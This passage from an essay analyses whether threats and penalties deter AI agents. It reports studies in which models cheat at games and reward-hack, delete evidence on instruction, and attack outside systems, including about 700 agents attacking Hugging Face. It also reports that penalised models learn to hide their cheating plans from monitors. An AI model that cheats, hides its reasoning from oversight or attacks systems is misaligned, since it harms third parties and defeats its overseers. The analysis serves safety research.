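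One experiment tested punishment more directly, in a game where players decide how many tokens to contribute to a group. In the original study with people, contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens when players could punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that when language models of various sizes took the players' places, the possibility of punishment lowered final contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. People often retaliate after being punished, but the models showed almost no sign of this. The game was simple, and a program had to extract the models' punishment decisions from free text. The result is a reason not to assume that models respond to sanctions as people do, but it is weak evidence of how a capable agent would respond to a credible threat of shutdown.

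In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), researchers gave five models games in which they could cheat. They varied two parts of the instructions:

- **Rules:** the ordinary rules of the game, an instruction to follow them strictly, or an explicit ban on cheating
- **Pressure:** an instruction to win, a promise of reward for winning and punishment for losing, or a warning that the model would be replaced if it lost

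Each model played ten games in each environment under each type of prompt. All five cheated less as the rules became stricter, though the researchers describe the effect as weaker than expected. The threatened penalties were for *losing*, so if anything they gave the models another reason to cheat. A test of deterrence would threaten to punish cheating, and vary both the penalty and the chance of discovery.

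### Instructions, training and barriers

Telling an agent not to do something is different from threatening it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes a test in which eight models received a short instruction to avoid reward hacking and to leave a task unfinished if they couldn't complete it honestly. Most cheated less than before, but six still cheated sometimes. Two Gemini models also exchanged 29% and 40% more messages, perhaps because the instruction gave them nothing constructive to do when a task was impossible. Other versions of the test gave the models a written policy, or combined the intervention with a channel for reporting the problem.

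*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compares a wider range of instructions. One is a request to cheat because it will help researchers find flaws, and another is a statement that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would cheat. Neither includes a threat, which would rely on the model wanting to avoid a penalty. An appeal to how a good AI behaves relies instead on values the model already has.

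*I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that many models followed illegal and harmful instructions to protect a company's interests. The threat of legal penalties might have made a human employee hesitate, but it evidently didn't restrain those models enough.

Much more encouragingly, OpenAI found that the instructions and software in its commercial product could cut attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold compared with the simpler prompts it uses for research. The experiments were preliminary, and the hundredfold figure may be the best result, not the typical one. OpenAI also changed the instructions and software together, so the result does not show how much the instructions contributed.

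If the same reduction had applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, fewer than seven would have taken part. The number might have been even lower, because the agents encouraged and helped one another, and so few might never have started. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the reduction came from threatening the agents.

Training works differently again, because it changes the model before anyone uses it. Becker's arithmetic fits this process well. Suppose a model can't solve a training task honestly, but gets one point for each cheat the grader misses. If the grader catches one cheat in four, it has to deduct more than three points for cheating to lose points on average. With a smaller penalty, training will tend to encourage cheating.

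Heavier penalties in training may teach a model to hide its cheating. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this in 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to leave the plans out and kept cheating. Improving the grader is therefore safer than increasing the penalty for the cheats it catches.

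Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) describes four ways to discourage cyberattacks. A country can threaten punishment, defend itself well enough to make an attack futile, rely on ties that would make an attack hurt the attacker too, or appeal to norms whose violation would damage the attacker's reputation. OpenAI had ties to Hugging Face as a customer, and it had a reputation to protect. Neither prevented the attack, because the agents weren't weighing OpenAI's interests and the people who might have weighed them didn't know about it.

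Good defences, such as a server that rejects stolen passwords, keep an agent out whether or not it fears the consequences. But a failed attempt may not discourage an agent as it would a human burglar, because trying somewhere else takes the agent very little effort. When Anthropic's unreleased model couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others. Better security at one company may therefore just send an agent on to the next, while a barrier around the agent protects all of them. Building that barrier is up to whoever runs the agent, and a penalty can give them a reason to do it.
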